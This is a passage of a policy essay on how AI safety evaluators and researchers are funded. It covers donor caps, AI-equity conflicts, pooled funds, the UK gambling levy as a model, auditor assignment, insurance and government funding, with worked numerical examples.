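A cap limits how much damage any one donor can do by leaving. It also limits growth. If an institute raises $2 million elsewhere and caps each donor at 25% of the total, the most it can take from a large donor is:

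$2 million × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = $0.67 million

A 50% cap would allow $2 million, and a 10% cap only about $220,000. A strict cap could keep a new institute too small to do its job, so it might make sense to start at 50% and lower the cap over several years.

An ordinary cap on donations limits each donor separately, so it misses a group of donors who all own shares in the same company. An institute could fix this by applying the cap to their combined donations, but the donors would have to disclose what they own.

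### Selling or giving away AI equity

Donors can also deal with the conflict by selling all their AI shares. They then no longer lose money when a grantee's report hurts an AI company, and their future grants no longer depend on its share price. If the shares later rise, however, the donors will have less to give away than if they had kept them.

Under the AHA/ACC rules, the tie created by owning publicly traded shares ends the day a person sells them. This is reasonable for the financial interest, but a company founder who sells will still have the same friends and opinions the next day.

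Giving shares to a charity reduces a conflict of interest less than selling them does. The donor no longer profits personally, but the charity's grant budget still depends on the share price until the charity sells, as with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic stake. The heart associations similarly count consulting fees as a financial tie even if the doctor gives them all away.

### A worked example

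In this invented example, an evaluator is about to assess Company A, a frontier AI company. The evaluator's income is $8 million, of which $3.6 million (45%) comes from Foundation B. The foundation holds 30% of its endowment, or $600 million, in Company A shares. One of the evaluator's five reviewers left Company A ten months ago and has sold her shares.

| Rule | The former employee | The foundation |
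|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | Disclose the job | Name it as a funder of the work |
| PNAS | Disclose the job | Name it as a funder of the work |
| AHA/ACC | May vote, because she left more than six months ago | Depends on how broadly one reads the rule |
| US House testimony | Her CV should show the job | No disclosure of private funding |
| AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard | Passes the question about current jobs, but a general duty to disclose conflicts may apply | The same general duty may apply |
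| METR's donation rule | Does not apply | May accept the grant, unless an employee of a frontier AI company directed it |
| A 25% cap | Does not apply | Must cut the grant by $2.1 million |

The rules deal much better with the former employee than with the foundation. None of them specifically requires the evaluator to publish the foundation's shareholding, although a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover it.

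The AHA/ACC rules show how hard it is to apply a rule for individuals to an institution's main donor. They treat a tie as relevant if a person has a reasonable chance of gaining or losing from the document. A broad reading would bar all five reviewers from voting, because the foundation pays much of their salaries and might not renew the grant, while a narrow reading would not count the foundation's funding at all.

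The cap would shrink the evaluator's budget by 27%, because with $4.4 million from other donors it could keep only $1.5 million of the foundation's grant.

A cheaper option would be for the foundation to renew the grant for several years before the assessment begins. The staff would then have less to fear from publishing a harsh report, though the foundation would give up the power to stop funding poor work. The former employee could check technical facts without helping to decide the findings. If a second evaluator without these ties tested the same model, readers could compare the two reports. The disclosure statement might then read:

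> Foundation B supplied $3.6 million, or 45%, of our income this year. It owns shares in Company A worth about $600 million, which is 30% of its endowment, and would lose money if this report lowered the company's value. The foundation renewed our grant through 2029 before we began, and it did not see the report before publication. One of our five reviewers worked for Company A until ten months before the assessment. She owns no shares in the company and is not discussing a job there. She checked technical facts but took no part in deciding our findings. Company A gave us access to its models and could refuse us access in future. Evaluator C, which receives no money from Company A or Foundation B, has tested the same model, and we are publishing its report alongside ours.

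The reviewers would still know that their largest grant runs out in 2029 and that Company A will decide whether they can test its next model.

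## Would pooled funds, levies or public money be safer?

Pooled funds, levies and public money all make it harder for one donor or company to punish a critic by withholding money. But donors to a pooled fund may share a financial interest, while levies and public money give more power to governments, which have interests of their own. An AI company may still be able to choose who tests its models, even if someone else pays for the tests.

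### What a pooled fund needs

A pooled fund combines several donors' money and gives the choice of grants to a separate body. It needs four features to weaken donors' control over grantees:

- Several donors of similar size, so that the fund can survive if one leaves.
- No earmarks. If each donor can say what its share is for, the fund is little more than a shared bank account.
- A decision-making body whose members donors cannot remove because they dislike a grant.
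- Commitments lasting several years, so that a donor cannot respond to an unwelcome report by cutting off the money immediately.

Suppose five donors each give $10 million a year to a $50 million fund. If one leaves, the fund loses a fifth of its budget. If each donor pledges for five years and one pledge expires each year, only $10 million of the annual budget is up for renewal in any year.

Now suppose that all five donors hold 60% of their wealth in the same AI company, and that each gives a fixed share of its wealth every year. If the company's share price halves, each donor loses 30% of its wealth, and the fund's income falls to $35 million. That is worse than losing a donor, although nobody has chosen to leave. If only two of the five owned the shares, the same crash would leave the fund with $44 million:

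(3 × $10 million) + (2 × $7 million) = $44 million

Even if the price never falls, a fund director who wanted all five donors to renew their pledges would have a reason not to pay for a report that threatened the company's value.

Pooling can also leave groups with fewer places to apply. If five donors dismiss their own grantmakers and rely on one team, an applicant that team dislikes has nowhere else to apply. This is a serious drawback in AI safety, where grantmakers already come from a narrow circle.

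### Who decides, and who can leave?

The Global Fund and Gavi give donors seats on their boards. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues describe both as partnerships in which public and private bodies make decisions together. On the Global Fund's board, donors have ten votes, and recipient countries, charities and affected communities have another ten. A motion needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so donors can block a decision but cannot pass one alone. Gavi buys vaccines, and its board includes vaccine makers. An AI fund with the same structure would give a company such as OpenAI a seat on the board of the body that paid for tests of its models.

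Donors to both funds pledge money for several years, but a balanced board cannot stop them from leaving. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi because he objected to its approach to vaccine safety.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a closer model for research on an industry's own products. It has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. About half of its core budget has usually come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the other half from vehicle and engine makers. One committee chooses the studies and a separate one reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whichever side they favour.

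In 2000, the institute published a reanalysis of two major studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked both studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them, even though the findings supported stricter pollution rules that could cost the institute's industry sponsors money. One case doesn't prove that the institute is always impartial, but an institute captured by its sponsors would have been reluctant to publish this result.

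The institute would lose about half its core funding if either side left, so the number of donors offers it little protection. Its main advantage is that the regulator and the companies want different things. An AI institute with the same structure would lose this advantage if the government wanted AI companies to grow quickly and saw safety research as an obstacle.

The AI Safety Fund pools money from AI companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up in 2023 with more than $10 million. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Independent management matters because the companies, though competitors, may all dislike research that supports stricter regulation.

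The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, uses a group of recommenders to divide its money among applicants. After studying the applications, each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. Software then simulates spending the money in small steps, and at each step a recommender's share goes to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollars most.

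One enthusiastic recommender can therefore win money for a group that the others would have voted down. This could help an unpopular critic of AI companies. But the funders decide how much weight each recommender gets and have the final say on grants. Most of the money also comes from one person, so the process broadens the advice he receives without making the fund independent of him.

Longview's pooled funds have several donors, and its staff choose the grants. A donor cannot direct a particular grant but can stop contributing. Longview also advises wealthy people on their personal giving, so its staff may have reason to keep a donor happy even when that donor provides only a small share of a pooled fund's money.

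| Fund | Who pays | Who chooses the grants | Who could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Mostly governments | A board with equal votes for donors and the recipients' side | Any donor |
| Gavi | Governments and the Gates Foundation | A board that includes donors, recipient countries and vaccine makers | Any donor |
| Health Effects Institute | The US environment agency and vehicle makers | A research committee | Either side, with about half of the core budget |
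| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | An independent nonprofit at first | Any company or philanthropist |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Tallinn | Recommenders advise, funders decide | Tallinn, with most of the money |
| Longview's pooled funds | Several donors | Longview's staff | Any donor |

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a much larger fund for outside assessments. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Anthropic might be willing to join, since it says it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying its own evaluator.

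Tlaie had a possible interest in the proposal because he was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates AI companies and might apply to such a fund. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but it has a bigger problem: companies would join voluntarily, so the one with the most to fear from outside tests could refuse to pay.

### Britain's gambling levy

In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary payments with a compulsory levy. Companies previously had to give money each year to research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but they could choose how much to give and to whom. Drink and Drugs News' *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators* reports that some paid as little as £1 a year.

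The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gives two main reasons for the change. Many companies were not paying their fair share, and there was a perception that the industry improperly influenced where the money went and how recipients used it. The government said this perception had eroded trust in existing services, and it did not have to prove that any particular company had changed a study.

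The levy is a percentage of a company's gross gambling yield in the previous year, roughly what it kept from customers' bets after paying winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the main rates.

| Type of gambling business | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
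| Family entertainment centres and pool betting | 0.1% |

An online gambling company with a yield of £500 million owes £5.5 million, whether the latest research helps or hurts its business. The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies, collects the money. WHO's dues are also compulsory, but WHO has no comparable power over a country that refuses to pay.

Public bodies decide how to spend the levy, and the UK government says the industry will have "no say". Half goes to NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments for treatment. Another 30% goes to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, and to the Scottish and Welsh governments for prevention. The remaining 20% pays for research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder.

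### What the levy has done so far

The levy raised more than the government expected. The government had calculated that its original rates would bring in about £84 million a year, and increased them to reach £90–100 million. In December 2025, Murray (2025), a culture minister, told Parliament that the first year had raised just under £120 million, subject to final checks. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* suggests a slightly lower total, because it puts the 20% research share at £22.1 million:

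£22.1 million ÷ 0.20 = £110.5 million

Both figures are above the forecast. The research money has paid for 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 partnerships, four policy fellows and a research centre led by four universities. UKRI plans to spend about £20–25 million a year for five years, which gives researchers more security than annual donations would.

The prevention money has started to reach charities too. Evans (2026), in *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*, reports that OHID provisionally awarded that sum in November for work in England over two financial years. The awards range from £25,900 to just over £4 million. It is too early to tell whether the levy has reduced gambling harm or made research more critical of the industry. Researchers could test the effect on research by comparing studies from before and after the levy began.

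Gambling companies may still find ways to influence research. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* reports that UKRI's call for proposals for the £10 million centre required partnerships with organisations outside universities and listed industry as one possible type of partner. Researchers objected that this went against the purpose of the levy. UKRI had a plausible reason to allow such partnerships, because companies may have data that researchers need. But a researcher who needs a company's data has to stay on good terms with the company, even if it cannot withhold money. AI evaluators who need access to a company's models have the same problem.

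The change was also hard on some charities. GambleAware had distributed much of the voluntary money and had campaigned for years for a compulsory system. But its trustees decided to close the charity by 31 March 2026 because public bodies were taking over its work. SBC News (2026) reported that other charities worried about their future. DCMS offered three months of grants to organisations that had relied on the voluntary system but had not won money from the levy, according to its *Gambling Levy Transition Fund application guidance*.

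NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* took over commissioning gambling treatment in England on 1 April 2026, even though the government is abolishing NHS England. Charities no longer have to worry about offending gambling companies, but they now depend on a few public bodies that ministers can reorganise.

A levy on AI companies at the online gambling rate of 1.1% would raise $550 million a year from a company with revenue of $50 billion, about as much as the main AI safety funders together gave in 2025. A much lower rate could support outside testing. Levy income would still depend on the industry's size, but company revenue usually changes less suddenly than share prices. A company would also have to keep paying when it disliked the results.

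### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists published its proposal for a clearinghouse on 28 September 2026. Congress would create a federal body to oversee private firms that audit AI companies. The clearinghouse would:

- accredit auditors that met minimum standards;
- collect fees from AI companies that opted in;
- use the fees to support auditors, including new firms;
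- choose which auditor examined which company.

The proposal compares this with the accounting industry, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies. It favors private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The loss of independence is also a problem for the proposal, because a president who could pressure an agency might be able to pressure the clearinghouse too.

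Assigning auditors removes a conflict that pooling the money does not. Suppose an audit pays $4 million and five accredited firms could do it. If the company chooses, a firm that writes a lenient report might have an 80% chance of getting next year's audit, and a firm that writes a harsh one a 30% chance. The expected cost of being harsh is:

(0.80 − 0.30) × $4 million = $2 million

If a pooled fund paid for the audit but the company still chose the audit firm, this cost would stay the same. If the clearinghouse assigned firms at random, each would have a 20% chance of the next audit whatever it wrote, and the cost would disappear. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would have a similar effect because it would choose the assessors as well as pay them.

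An experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this reasoning. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

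The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its users. A clearinghouse for AI would probably need its own staff to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

Having a clearinghouse assign auditors would not remove every financial tie. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a similar conflict, so the clearinghouse would have to ban such business or exclude Accenture from Anthropic's audits. Because few firms are qualified, it might struggle to find one with no ties.

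The fee system's main weakness is that companies could opt out, so reckless companies might stay away while careful ones joined to reassure their customers. Congress could solve this by making participation compulsory, which would turn the fee into a levy. The law would also need to guarantee auditors access to models and internal records. Otherwise a company that could not choose its auditor could still make the audit impossible by withholding them.

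### Audit laws, insurers and standards

The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, was the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company subject to such a rule cannot respond to a harsh report by stopping audits altogether.

However, if developers hire and pay their own auditors, as public companies do, the auditors will have a reason to please them even when the audit is required. Illinois could reduce this pressure by appointing the auditors, or at least by requiring a company to explain publicly why it replaced one.

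LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for governments to license private organisations that would compete to certify AI companies. Developers would pick their own certifier, which creates the same conflict. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money.

This would give the insurer a strong reason to be accurate about ordinary accidents, but it would work less well for catastrophes. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can lose no more than $5 billion, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a $5 billion disaster from a $500 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurance but warn that AI risks are harder to insure than the more local risks of the car industry.

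Someone also has to decide what an audit should measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the bodies that set safety standards should be separate, in structure and finances, from those that test models against them. It also argues that only "neutral, non-industry money" should pay for the standards. This would prevent AI companies from buying easier tests. But the paper leaves open whether a foundation with billions of dollars in AI shares counts as neutral, and a rule that excluded only companies would let such a foundation pay.

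*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring AI systems after release. It calls sustained non-industry funding the most valuable structural step towards independent monitoring, and suggests that philanthropy could pay to start it now. The paper draws on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and did not test how different ways of funding monitors compare. It also leaves open the same question about donors who hold AI equity.

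### Government money

An institute funded by taxpayers has to please a government instead of a foundation's grantmakers or a donor who owns AI shares. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

That changed the agenda as clearly as any private donor could. The government may have had good reasons to concentrate on security, and ministers, unlike donors, answer to Parliament for such choices. But a researcher whose subject has fallen out of favour may see little difference between a minister's decision and a donor's.

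Governments also have economic interests in AI. When Britain renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A government that wants a company's investment or products has a reason to avoid a dispute with that company over safety tests. The institute has also relied on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, so public money did not solve the problem of access.

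Pay is another difficulty. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and AI companies can offer far more than a civil service salary. If an institute started with 40 specialists and a quarter of them left each year, fewer than 23 would remain after two years:

40 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 22.5

The institute could hire replacements, but they would take time to learn the work. Staff who hoped to move to an AI company might also hesitate to criticise it. Higher pay would help with both problems. A levy could cover it without taking money from other public services, although a government might still refuse to pay AI specialists much more than other officials.

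Some governments fund AI safety research jointly with private donors. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The US National Science Foundation had earlier run a joint programme with Open Philanthropy.

Joint programmes pay for more research and let a public body apply its usual rules for reviewing proposals. They can resemble the Health Effects Institute if the public side chooses the grants. But a donor who offers money only for a particular subject can draw public money towards it, as the Gates Foundation did when it promised to match extra German contributions to Gavi. Who writes the call for proposals and who can veto a grant therefore matter more than how much each side pays.

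### What each safeguard blocks

These measures work best in combination. For example, a levy could pay auditors, a clearinghouse could assign them, and the law could guarantee them access to the companies' models. This system would not help a think tank that advises on AI law, because nobody can assign it a subject without limiting its independence. A pooled fund with varied donors, or core funding from several separate donors, would help it more.

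| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some embarrassing grants, if publicity deters them | Readers often allow too little for a conflict they know about |
| Recusal | A vote by someone with a personal tie | The whole institution may depend on the same donor |
| Refusing money | Fear of losing that donor's grant | The remaining donors become more important |
| A cap on each donor's share | Collapse when one donor leaves | Several donors may own the same AI shares |
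| Selling AI equity | The donor's financial stake in AI companies | The donor still chooses which groups to fund |
| Core funding | A donor's choice of individual projects | The donor may not renew the grant |
| A pooled fund with all four features | Punishment of a grantee by one donor | Donors may share an interest, and applicants have fewer places to apply |
| A levy | A company's power to stop paying its critics | Governments decide who gets the money |
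| Assigned auditors | A company's choice of a lenient auditor | Auditors may want jobs or other business from the company |
| A legal right of access | A company's power to shut out a critic | Regulators may not enforce it |
| Public money | Private donors' control of the budget | Ministers can change the agenda or cut the funding |
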